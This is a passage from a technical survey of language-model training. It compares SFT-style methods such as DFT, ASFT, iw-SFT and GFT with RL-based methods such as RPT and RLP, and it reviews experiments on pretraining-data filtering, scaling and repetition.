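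For RL they use outcome supervision instead, which compares only the final estimate with the right answer. After *k* steps the loss is proportional to (1 − *vs*) to the power 2*k*, so in a direction the model has nearly mastered, the gradient is close to zero and the model learns almost nothing. In a very unfamiliar direction, the loss is so steep that training diverges unless the updates are tiny. With three reasoning steps, the loss curves 1,600 times as sharply in the table's neglected direction as in the well-represented one. Outcome supervision therefore works best on tasks that the model has partly learned. It also needs many examples, because near the threshold, small differences between prompts can determine whether errors shrink or grow.

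Javanmard and colleagues checked these predictions on a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. As they added prompts, test loss fell and then rose with SFT, but kept falling with outcome supervision. The network was nonlinear and much less idealised than the one in the proofs, but the task was still synthetic regression, so the results are weak evidence about language. SFT also ran for 100 training steps and outcome supervision for 12,000, so the two conditions differed in more than the kind of supervision.

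A more serious limit is that Javanmard and colleagues' version of RL has no sampling and no policy gradient, as they acknowledge. Outcome supervision shows the model the correct final answer, which in 400 dimensions is 400 numbers, whereas a pass/fail grade would supply one bit. The model can learn from an answer it would never have produced, so the coverage that Cov_N measures is irrelevant here. The analysis is better evidence about supervising final answers instead of reasoning steps than about RL as developers practise it.

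### Where the accounts agree and disagree

Three of the accounts predict that post-training on outcomes needs a partly competent starting model. In the information account, a model that always fails learns nothing from its marks. In the mixture analysis, RL can't amplify a method that pretraining never learned. In the regression model, reasoning steps in a neglected direction make the error grow. Swamy and colleagues' argument is about how many comparisons it takes to learn a checker or a policy, and makes no direct prediction about the starting model.

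These accounts differ on how much data RL needs. The information account implies that it needs many episodes because each supplies so little information. The regression model also implies that it needs many examples, even though each one reveals the whole answer. But in the parity experiments a short run of RL was enough, and when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts used for sampling, the summaries barely improved. The amount probably depends on how much the model has to change, because building a new method takes many more bits than choosing one the model has already learned.

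Giving RL more informative feedback than pass or fail would help distinguish the first two explanations. If scarce information is the bottleneck, the model should then need fewer episodes. It will still need many examples, even when shown the full answer, if the problem is a steep, unstable loss.

The information account and the regression model both imply that examples the base model finds hard are more useful for SFT, but of the two, only the regression model predicts that adding good examples can hurt. In the mixture analysis, adding good examples can also hurt, because it changes the proportions of the data. If half the parity examples are long, greedy decoding is always right. Adding enough short examples to bring the long share down to a quarter makes it no better than guessing, even though every long example is still there and every added answer is correct. The remedy in this case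 is to change the proportions, whereas the regression model implies using a smaller dataset.

Counting bits also doesn't explain why RL's advantage disappeared in the ROUGE-L experiment. That experiment changed how complicated a checker had to be, but the training data still consisted of one preference per pair of summaries, as in the experiments where going through a reward model helped.

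## Experiments with training methods built on the equivalence

SFT written as a policy gradient has a weight of 1/π that ordinary RL lacks, and it learns from responses the model didn't write. If the two belong to one family, changing the weight or the source of the responses should give one method some of the other's strengths. Researchers have tried making SFT behave more like RL and running RL on the kind of text normally used for pretraining.

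### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues followed their gradient identity with a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DFT}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big[\pi_\theta(y_t)\big]\,\log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

The sg means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. The multiplier cancels the 1/π in SFT's gradient, so DFT maximizes the token's probability, whereas SFT maximizes its log probability. In RL terms, the model gets a reward of 1 for matching the demonstrator's next token, and DFT computes the expected update exactly instead of estimating it from samples. As in the earlier comparison of SFT with match-reward RL, DFT and SFT treat familiar tokens almost identically, but DFT barely updates on surprising ones.

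Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, which ranges from school exercises to olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, averaged 15.92% on five tests before training, 18.01% after SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On olympiad problems, SFT lowered its score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. DFT beat SFT on average for all five models, though it raised LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started with little mathematical ability, only from 1.19% to 4.65%. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT also beat SFT at each of four learning rates, so a badly tuned baseline doesn't explain the gap.

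They then had the same model attempt each of 100,000 problems four times and kept the roughly 140,000 correct solutions as training data. SFT on these solutions gave an average of 23.97%, and DFT gave 35.43%. GRPO, which sampled new solutions throughout training, reached 32.00%.

DFT follows the RL derivation only loosely. The identity for whole responses calls for multiplying the loss by the probability of the whole response. Wu and colleagues also tried this, and the average was 15.75%, slightly below the untrained model's. That is to be expected, since the probability of a whole demonstration is usually so small that the loss almost vanishes. The version that works gives a separate reward at every token, always with the demonstrator's earlier tokens as context. It uses RL's weighting but has no exploration and no reward for a finished answer.

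### Why ignoring unlikely tokens can help

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repeated the mathematics comparison with a loss equivalent to DFT and got similar results, 17.00% for SFT and 32.75% for DFT on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Ordinary SFT that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 reached 32.04%. That cutoff is not derived from a policy gradient, and it leaves the weight 1/π in place for the other tokens, so removing the unlikely tokens seems to account for most of the gain.

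In a further experiment, they ranked the training tokens by the probability the model gave them before training. With each of three loss functions, training on only the most probable tenth gave the largest improvement of all. The model must already have been nearly certain of those tokens, so they can't have taught it much mathematics, but they could have made it more consistent.

Consistency matters a great deal in these tests because Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability the model gives it. If a solution takes 300 tokens and the model has a 1% chance at each one of drawing a token that ruins the solution, it finishes without such an error 5% of the time. Cutting the chance to 0.1% raises this to 74%, even if the model's preferred token was already right at every step. DFT sharpens a model in this way, because a fixed reward for matching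 the experts favours always giving their most common answer over giving each answer as often as they do.

Gan and colleagues provide indirect support for this explanation. They trained the same model on NuminaMath with DFT, and it scored 64% on the MATH test, close to the 65% that Wu and colleagues reported on a 500-problem subset. But their SFT model scored 61%, compared with 44% in the earlier experiment, and their untrained model scored 47%, compared with 32%. Less random sampling would produce this pattern, since it helps a model with spread-out probabilities more than one with concentrated probabilities, although the training runs may also have differed. DFT's advantage over SFT shrank from 21 points to 4, mostly because SFT did better.

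DFT may also compensate for poor demonstrations. When Wu and colleagues trained instead on solutions from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, filtered for correct answers, SFT reached 29.16%, almost as high as DFT on the original data. DFT still added 9 points on the filtered R1 data, compared with nearly 14 on the original. Many of the tokens that DFT left at low probability were commas and words such as "the" and "let", where a demonstrator's choice often reflects style more than reasoning.

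### Where the reweighting fails

A surprising token can also be the very fact the demonstration is meant to teach. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into a search engine, Wu and colleagues found that SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%.

Li and colleagues looked for a general pattern by comparing domains. As a rough measure of what a model already knows, they used the average probability it gave the training tokens before fine-tuning. Their results for LLaMA-3.1-8B were:

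| Domain | Average probability before training | Score before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Words drawn in keyboard characters | about 0.01 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

The result in the last row is clearer for Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to read 35% of the drawn words exactly with SFT and none with DFT. After DFT, its answers were also much less similar to the right words than before training. This is likely because a model that can't yet connect a drawing to a word earns the most reward for matching by always guessing common characters.

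DFT learns unfamiliar tokens much more slowly than SFT. Suppose training could adjust one token's score and nothing else. Raising its probability from 1% to 50% would take about 19 times as many small steps with DFT as with SFT. Starting from 0.01%, it would take almost 1,000 times as many. This is because SFT makes its largest updates when the token is least likely, while DFT's updates stay very small until the token has become fairly likely.

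Li and colleagues tested losses between these extremes by multiplying SFT's gradient for each token by the token's probability raised to a power α. A power of 0 gives SFT and a power of 1 gives DFT. In mathematics, accuracy rose until α reached about 1 and then stayed level. On the drawn words, the lowest value they tried, 0.1, worked best. The better choice also depended on model size. In general instruction tuning with identical data, SFT won head-to-head comparisons at 3 billion parameters and DFT won at 14 billion.

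The average probability is a quick diagnostic, but it doesn't distinguish a model that knows a domain from one that is confidently wrong about it. A domain can also look new when the model already has much of the knowledge. When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions, DFT averaged 29.2% on three medical tests and SFT averaged 33.4%. With 100,000 questions, DFT was ahead, 38.1% to 35.7%. DFT's slow start would explain this, because ten times as much data meant ten times as many training steps.

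### Anchored SFT

Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's failures to drift. DFT gives most weight to tokens the model already considers likely, which raises their probability further, and nothing constrains the rest of the distribution. Their remedy, anchored SFT (ASFT), adds a penalty of 0.05 times the forward KL divergence between the base model and the trained one.

Training on 10,000 medical questions with ASFT raised LLaMA-2-7B's average on medical tests from 31.4% to 42.0%. Ordinary SFT with a KL penalty gave 31.0%, so the benefit came from combining the penalty with DFT. On programming tests, ASFT scored 27.0%, barely above SFT's 26.4%, while DFT left the model slightly worse than before training. In mathematics, ASFT beat DFT by 4.5 points with 100,000 training examples but lost by half a point with 30,000. Zhu and colleagues give two different averages for DFT on the medical tests with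 10,000 examples, 29.2% and 26.0%, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

DAPO, an RL method related to GRPO, reached 42.3% in the same medical comparison. Marking multiple-choice answers provides very little medical information, so LLaMA-2-7B probably already contained more medical knowledge than its initial score suggested, and ASFT may have brought out the same knowledge. ASFT took about 40 minutes on one processor, while DAPO took more than 21 hours. ASFT's main drawback was that memory use more than doubled, because training had to keep a copy of the base model. A version that trained only a small add-on avoided this increase and still averaged 39.5%.

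### Importance-weighted SFT

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* introduces iw-SFT, a method that reweights whole responses. It gives an accepted response more weight as the model comes to favour it, which tightens the lower bound on expected reward. Qin and Springenberg used it to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 carefully selected reasoning examples. The model scored 66.7% on the American mathematics competition AIME 2024, compared with 56.7% for plain SFT on the same examples.

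AIME has 30 problems, so this is the difference between 20 correct answers and 17. The same model gained 3.5 points on a set of hard science questions and 0.4 on a larger mathematics test. Qin and Springenberg took most of the baseline scores from the work that introduced the examples, so some of the difference could also come from how the two teams trained or tested their models.

Their robot-control experiments measure the effect of the new weights separately from that of a simpler change, repeating better demonstrations more often. They trained policies to move three simulated bodies, using records from an RL agent that was still learning. SFT on the best tenth of the records averaged 57.6 points. Repeating the better ones more often raised this to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2. Conservative Q-learning, an established offline RL method, averaged 72.6. When the records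 came from an expert, all three versions of SFT did about equally well, presumably because there were few bad actions to down-weight.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot first learned from partly successful attempts and then from a few complete ones. Plain SFT in the second stage scored 45.6, repeating better demonstrations raised the score to 58.2, and adding importance weights raised it to 61.8. The last two scores differ by less than the variation between training runs, so most of the improvement in this task came from using graded data, which needs no change to the SFT loss.

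Other teams' results with iw-SFT resemble those for DFT. Wu and colleagues found that iw-SFT reached 39.6% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 37.2% for DFT and 23.6% for SFT, but did worse than SFT on LLaMA-3.2-3B. Zhu and colleagues found no advantage over SFT in medicine or programming, and their iw-SFT training runs took about 16 times as long. A weight that grows as the model becomes more likely to produce a response can reinforce good behaviour, but it includes no independent measure of whether the behaviour is good.

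### Adding rewards and the model's own samples

Group Fine-Tuning (GFT), which Gan and colleagues introduced in 2026, goes further towards RL. For each problem, it collects one solution from an expert, three from a stronger model and four from the model being trained. It scores all eight with a rule and compares the scores within the group, as GRPO does. GFT also limits the influence of unlikely tokens by applying DFT's multiplier to tokens below a probability threshold and SFT's full loss to those above it. A threshold of about 0.7 worked best.

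These are the averages of their results on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Before | SFT | DFT | ASFT | GRPO | GFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.5 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 43.6 | 49.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3 | 53.6 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 58.8 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36.6 | 40.0 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 41.3 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.0 | 34.4 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 37.3 | 40.4 |

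ASFT beat SFT on only one of the four models. Both SFT and DFT made the LLaMA model worse, and DFT did more damage, leaving it below its original score on five of the six tests. This model had already been through post-training and could do much of the mathematics, so familiarity with the domain didn't prevent the decline. Imitating the NuminaMath solutions may have replaced better ways of solving problems with worse ones, and a method that concentrates the model's outputs around those solutions could make the decline larger.

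GFT and GRPO each used eight solutions for each of 10,000 problems, while the SFT methods used one solution for each of 100,000. These totals are roughly similar, but GFT also had a checker and help from a stronger model. The stronger model's solutions contributed little by themselves, since adding them to SFT raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average by only 1 point. Gan and colleagues also tested GFT with each of its two parts removed in turn. On MATH, the same model scored 60.7% with plain SFT, 63.9% with only the limit on unlikely tokens, 66.0% with only the group comparison and 70.5% with both. Comparing good solutions with bad ones therefore helped more than limiting unlikely tokens, and combining the two helped most.

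The mix of solutions also mattered. In a separate comparison on three tests, groups of eight demonstrations averaged 24.8%, groups of eight solutions by the model itself averaged 30.8%, and groups with two demonstrations and six of the model's own solutions averaged 45.6%. If all eight demonstrations are correct, they earn the same score and the model learns nothing from them. The same problem arises on a hard problem, where the model's own attempts may all be wrong. Including a couple of demonstrations guarantees a correct solution to compare with the wrong ones.

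Gan and colleagues also say that GFT preserves variety, citing its scores for pass@128 and pass@256. But for every method, the average score falls slightly from 128 samples to 256, and several scores nearly equal the ordinary accuracies. The scores look like average accuracy over many samples, so they are weak evidence about coverage.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training

The methods so far keep the demonstrations and change how training uses them. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) instead turned next-token prediction into an RL problem, a method they call Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT). The model reads part of a document, reasons in writing about what comes next, and then guesses. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then makes the reasoning that led to correct guesses more likely. RPT can therefore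 use ordinary text for RL without human marking.

This takes a great deal of compute per token. Dong and colleagues trained on 256 positions per step for 1,000 steps, using eight responses of up to about 8,000 tokens at each position. They therefore needed about two million responses to learn from 256,000 positions, which ordinary pretraining would cover in 63 sequences of 4,096 tokens. The marks can't provide more information about the document than the real token would, so any benefit has to come from the reasoning the model practises. To avoid using this much compute on easy tokens, Dong and colleagues used a small model to find the positions where the next token was hard to predict.

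The name is also somewhat misleading, because RPT began with R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a pretrained model that had already learned to reason from R1's solutions. Even this model predicted only 3.3% of the easiest selected tokens in held-out mathematics text when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% when it simply output its most probable token. With eight attempts at each position, it guessed correctly at least once for 8.5% to 19% of them, depending on the wording of the prompt. GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce at the other positions. An untrained model would have almost no chance of an early reward, so RPT depends on ordinary pretraining for coverage.

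After training, the model correctly predicted 45.1% of the easiest tokens and 23.8% of the hardest when it reasoned first, compared with 41.6% and 20.4% for the starting model predicting directly. Accuracy kept rising with more computation, although Dong and colleagues fitted a three-parameter curve to this trend using only six checkpoints. Accuracy on question answering also rose, from 68.9% to 71.1% on a broad test of academic knowledge and from 36.1% to 39.0% on a set of graduate-level questions.

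Dong and colleagues then gave each model a short run of ordinary RL on problems with checkable answers:

| Model | Before this RL | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.2 | 52.7 |
| Starting model after more next-token training | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Starting model after RPT | 56.3 | 58.3 |

RPT's model began about 5 points ahead and kept roughly that lead. With 200 test questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 3.5 points, so the slightly larger improvement during RL could easily be chance. The training text for the middle row consisted of 4,428 competition problems with finished solutions. Imitating those could easily have undone the model's tendency to reason at length, which may explain the collapse in that row.

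None of these comparisons used equal amounts of computation. Next-token training used the same text but far less computation, and the original model received no extra training. The most useful comparison would be ordinary RL on the same competition problems, with rewards for correct final answers and as many sampled responses as RPT used. If that worked equally well, the improvement would come from practice at mathematical reasoning, and predicting the text would add nothing. RPT also needs to be tested on general web text before anyone can treat it as a replacement for pretraining.

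### Which reward suits ordinary text?

On ordinary text, a model trained with an exact-match reward does best by always guessing the most common continuation, the same drawback seen earlier with disagreeing experts. After "we can go over some", a writer might continue with "examples", "steps" or "methods", but the model does best by guessing only the most common of these. RPT's accuracy scores can therefore improve while the model becomes worse at representing the range of things people write. Dong and colleagues found similar performance with several other reward rules, including partial credit for wrong guesses, but these rules still gave full reward only for a correct guess.

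RL on Pre-Training Data trains the model to predict the next segment of text instead of the next token. If a segment has 30 tokens, one round of reasoning covers 30 times as much text as in RPT. But a model will almost never reproduce a whole sentence word for word, so the reward has to depend on whether the prediction has the same meaning as the real segment. That requires a judge, which can make mistakes that the model may learn to exploit.

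RLP, another method in this family, keeps the next token as the target but rewards the thought that comes before it. The reward for a thought *c* is the increase in the log-probability of the token *x*ₜ that the writer actually used:

$$r(c) = \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A thought that raises the token's probability from 10% to 20% gets a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it to 5% gets −0.69. An exact-match reward would usually be zero for both thoughts, because the model would probably guess another token. RLP therefore gets a useful signal from far fewer samples, but it has to generate a thought and score the token with and without it.

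Dong and colleagues object to an earlier method with a similar reward because the model can exploit it by repeating the target token in its thought. But if the model has seen only the preceding text, naming the right token is a correct prediction rather than cheating. RLP uses RL to choose the thoughts and keeps the likelihood objective for the text. As in ordinary likelihood training, the logarithm preserves variety, which an exact-match reward tends to reduce.

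## Experiments on pretraining data: when filtering for quality helps and when it hurts

RPT and RLP change what a model learns from a given text. Developers who build pretraining corpora more often change the text, mainly by discarding web pages. The coverage theory suggests that this should help small models more than large ones, because a large model has room to represent bad answers alongside good ones. Experiments since 2025 mostly support that, but their results differ on how much to discard, and one found that discarding no pages worked best with enough compute.

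### How a quality classifier picks documents

The usual quality filter is a classifier trained to distinguish a small reference set of approved documents from ordinary web pages. Software first turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its content. The classifier uses these numbers to score every page in the crawl from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages, for example the top 10%.

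For a perfect classifier, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* shows that the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+p_{\mathrm{web}}(x)}$$

so a page's rank depends on how much more common such pages are in the reference set than on the web. Suppose recipes make up 10% of the reference set and 10% of the web, while physics explanations make up 1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web. A recipe scores 0.5 and a physics explanation scores 0.99. A strict filter therefore keeps the physics and drops the recipes, even though the reference set contains ten times as many recipes.

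The paper trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered at different levels of strictness, using several reference sets. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set. For most reference sets, it did so only at first. For two of the sets, models trained on strictly filtered text predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

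To find out why, the paper sorted one reference set into tenths by classifier score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the model's predictions on the top tenth and made them much worse on the bottom tenth. The filter in effect discarded the part of the reference set that looked like ordinary web text, which was further from the benchmark questions anyway. A rival method that tries to reproduce the reference set's proportions gave better predictions on a varied reference set but lower benchmark accuracy.

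The paper's most surprising result is that filtered web text can beat the high-quality set used to select it, though in this comparison that set was also filtered web text. The paper used OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, to select the top 20% of a crawl, and treated the selection as a high-quality set too large to run out. It then trained a second classifier on this set and kept only the top 1%. The model trained on the 1% scored 53.8%, against 50.1% for the model trained on the 20%. This may mean only that a very strict filter beat a looser one, and it doesn't show that web pages can beat textbooks.

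Another experiment in the paper tested whether high-scoring text is better to learn from in general. When the tokens in some documents were shuffled to make the text worse, models trained on mixtures with fewer shuffled documents usually did better, even on mixtures with more of them. But training on pages that the classifiers scored highly didn't generally help with low-scoring pages. This fits the finding that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style raises its score. The classifiers are useful for removing bad pages, but their rankings seem to reflect style and subject more than any general kind of quality.

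### Stricter filters for smaller budgets

Developers who judge filters by benchmark scores can also filter for the benchmarks explicitly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi et al., 2025) does this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The method ranks a sample of 10 million web documents by their similarity to each practice question from a benchmark, then scores each document by its best rank for any question. A fast classifier then learns to predict these scores for the rest of the crawl.

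Compute in these studies means the number of arithmetic operations in training (FLOPs), about six per parameter per training token. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Across more than 500 models, BETR needed a little over half as much compute as a leading classifier filter to reach the same accuracy, and about a fifth as much as training on unfiltered data.

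Mizrahi and colleagues then compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the text. The top 3% was best at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the top 10% at around 10²², and the top 30% beyond 10²³, though the last figure is a projection from smaller runs. They summarise the trend as

$$F_{\mathrm{opt}} = 4\times 10^{-5}\times C^{0.25}$$

where *F* is the percentage of tokens to keep and *C* is the compute. Ten thousand times more compute means keeping ten times as much text. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another curve may fit better near that limit. Their 100% wasn't the raw web either. It was Nemotron-CC, an already cleaned corpus in which 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens are model-written rewrites of web pages.

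The models in this comparison saw each document only once, so a shortage of good text doesn't explain why the strict filters did worse. When Mizrahi and colleagues only trained longer, without enlarging the model, the best filter loosened much more slowly. Both facts suggest that larger models get more out of noisy text, as one would expect if small models are limited by their capacity.

Filtering for benchmarks also narrows a model. After training on 1.4 trillion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter BETR model averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks it targeted, compared with 64.8% for the classifier filter. On 39 other benchmarks it averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the classifier filter. Filtering for a single benchmark was more harmful. A model whose data targeted HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 28.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge on which guessing gives 25%,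 while a model whose data targeted MMLU scored 53.0%. The model that targeted the 39 other benchmarks did slightly better than the classifier filter on both groups, so a strict filter can avoid narrowing a model if its targets are varied enough.

The ranking of other cleaning methods also changes as training grows. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite pages, and trained over 2,000 models on them. The curves of loss against scale often crossed. The best version also depended on whether compute, data or model size was the limit, so a filter chosen in small experiments may be the wrong one for the final run.

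### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where compute is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
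| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Pages a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates and with high quality scores | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and on the full sample, in some cases for 100 billion tokens or more, so the models saw the same text many times. They also tuned weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero. They wanted to find out how good a model each dataset could produce, regardless of compute. They mainly measured loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to unseen text, on three collections: ordinary cleaned web pages, educational web pages and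 model-written textbooks.

At 15 million parameters, the model trained on the full sample never caught up with those trained on data from the four looser filters. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the full sample outperformed those trained on any of the five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models did so sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on the full sample reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

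DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage in this comparison because 14 million tokens is only about a hundred novels. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of it, and the full sample still did better. On three question-answering benchmarks, the scores were much noisier but the trends were roughly the same.

Next they deliberately added two kinds of junk. The first was random strings built from 10,000 made-up words, which contain no information about language. It hurt small models, but the harm shrank as models grew, and a small dose of 20% helped slightly, possibly by discouraging memorisation. The second was new web pages with their words in random order. At 330 million parameters, adding as much as several times the original amount of text as shuffled pages lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens. Only the largest dose, eight times the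 original sample, had not yet helped by 100 billion tokens, and its loss was still falling.

The scrambled pages still contain some useful information because they came from outside the original sample. A page that mentions "France" and "Paris" still links the two after shuffling, and a model short of text can use that link. The experiment shows that a large model can learn from very bad versions of new pages, not that noise itself helps. One small drawback was that the advantage disappeared on the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to indicate whether the document is normal or scrambled.

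Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a simple linear model that has to learn several tasks with clearly different inputs. If the model has enough capacity, it fits each task separately and the bad ones do no harm. With too little capacity, it fails to learn the components that contribute least to the loss, which can be the useful ones when junk is common. The small transformer in the graph experiment on coverage reached the same limit.

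### From a small sample to the whole web

The full Common Crawl collection has 240 trillion tokens. To estimate when training on it would beat training on its RefinedWeb version, Mohri and colleagues drew samples of different sizes. To beat the best result from RefinedWeb, a 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a sample of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. The training needed therefore grew much faster than the sample. An 80-million-parameter model never beat the best RefinedWeb result on the largest sample.

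They extended these trends in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes over the crawl. Both gave a crossover near 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. At that scale, the first assumption implies a model with roughly 17 trillion parameters trained on about forty passes over the crawl, and the second implies one with roughly 170 trillion parameters.

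The agreement between the two methods is limited evidence, because both extrapolate from the same measurements to a corpus 24,000 times larger. The largest samples were also too small to contain many duplicates, which are common in the full crawl. After about 100 passes, loss began to rise again despite the weight decay, so a model that is too small may never reach a crossover. Mohri and colleagues accept that filtering still matters when compute is the bottleneck, and by their figures it is the bottleneck for every current training run on the full crawl.

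### What would make junk harmful

Scrambled pages and random strings are easy to tell apart from normal text, so a large enough model can learn to write them only when they fit the context. Mohri and colleagues expect harm from text that looks normal but gives wrong answers. A model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the claim, because nothing in the context marks it as unreliable.

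Their analysis gives a simple condition. Suppose a share *P* of the relevant documents have the right answer, and a filter keeps a fraction *t* of those and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of right documents afterwards is

$$\frac{Pt}{Pt+(1-P)f}$$

which is higher than *P* only if *t* is greater than *f*. If 90% of documents are right and the filter keeps 20% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the share rises to about 95%. But if the filter selects for polished writing, and the wrong documents are the polished ones, it might keep 5% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share then falls to 82%, and the model also has far fewer documents to learn from.

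Mohri and colleagues checked how often the crawl contradicts the correct answers to MMLU questions. They searched for documents with matching keywords and had a language model judge whether each one supported or refuted the answer. For astronomy they found on average 2.0 supporting documents per question and 0.14 refuting ones, and for medical genetics 2.8 and 0.23. Most documents did neither. On subjects like these, filtering for accuracy has little benefit, but the check covered only a few academic topics. Health advice or product reviews might be less accurate, and the crawl dates from before 2023, when the web had much less AI-written text.

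### One pass over everything or ten over a tenth

When a training run needs more text than a quality filter keeps, the developer must either repeat the filtered text or include text the filter rejected. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of a trillion tokens of web text, or 100 billion. A developer with enough compute for only 100 billion training tokens can make one pass, or epoch, over the filtered text, and should do so if the filter picks better pages than chance. A developer with enough compute for a trillion must choose between ten epochs over the filtered text and one over everything.

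Rereading is worth less than reading something new. A common formula, which Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, build on, says that *r* passes over *D* tokens are worth

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = D\left(1 + r_1\big(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\big)\right)$$

fresh tokens. The constant *r*₁ sets how fast the value of repetition fades. With *r*₁ at 15, ten passes are worth 7.8, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the same kind of ceiling. Applied to the example, the formula gives:

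| Training tokens | Passes over the filtered text | Worth in fresh tokens | Passes over everything | Worth in fresh tokens | Break-even value of a filtered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion | 0.1 | 100 billion | 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 10 | 0.78 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 1.3 |
| 4 trillion | 40 | 1.49 trillion | 4 | 3.72 trillion | 2.5 |
| 10 trillion | 100 | 1.60 trillion | 10 | 7.77 trillion | 4.9 |

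The last column shows how many average tokens of the full text a filtered token must be worth for filtering to help. If the discarded text is half as useful per token as the text the filter kept, a filtered token is worth 1.8 average ones, so filtering helps at a trillion training tokens and hurts at 4 trillion. If the discarded text is 80% as useful, filtering already hurts at a trillion. If it is worthless, filtering never hurts. So someone who believes that most of the web is slightly worse than the best of it should filter much less than someone who believes most of it is useless, and both should loosen the filter as compute grows.

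Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, compared one epoch with ten at about a quarter of this scale, training models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens. Ten epochs over DCLM-Baseline, which they describe as the top 10% of RefinedWeb, beat one epoch over RefinedWeb on an average of 22 tasks. Repetition still lowered the score, from 0.550 for a single epoch over DCLM-Baseline text to 0.523 for ten epochs over a tenth as much. The ten-epoch score was 0.489 with the usual weight decay, and doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the loss. Testing repetition only at the usual setting would therefore have overstated its harm.

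Fang and colleagues expect the result to reverse when data is much scarcer than compute, as the table suggests. They also varied how often individual documents appeared. When they had trillions of filtered tokens and needed 138 billion, one copy of each top-scoring document worked best. When they had only 280 billion to choose from, repeating the best documents several times and including some weaker ones worked better.

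### The German experiments

English has trillions of tokens of filtered web text, but most languages have far less, so developers working in them must choose sooner between repeating a smaller set of documents and training on a broader one. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, studied this choice in German, starting from about 500 million web documents. They trained three classifiers to identify coherent text, pages rich in facts and clear explanations, respectively. The documents that passed all three contained 28 billion tokens.

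They trained 350-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each and tested them on six benchmarks translated into German:

| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Rich in facts | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Clear explanations | 33 billion | 3 | 38.6 |
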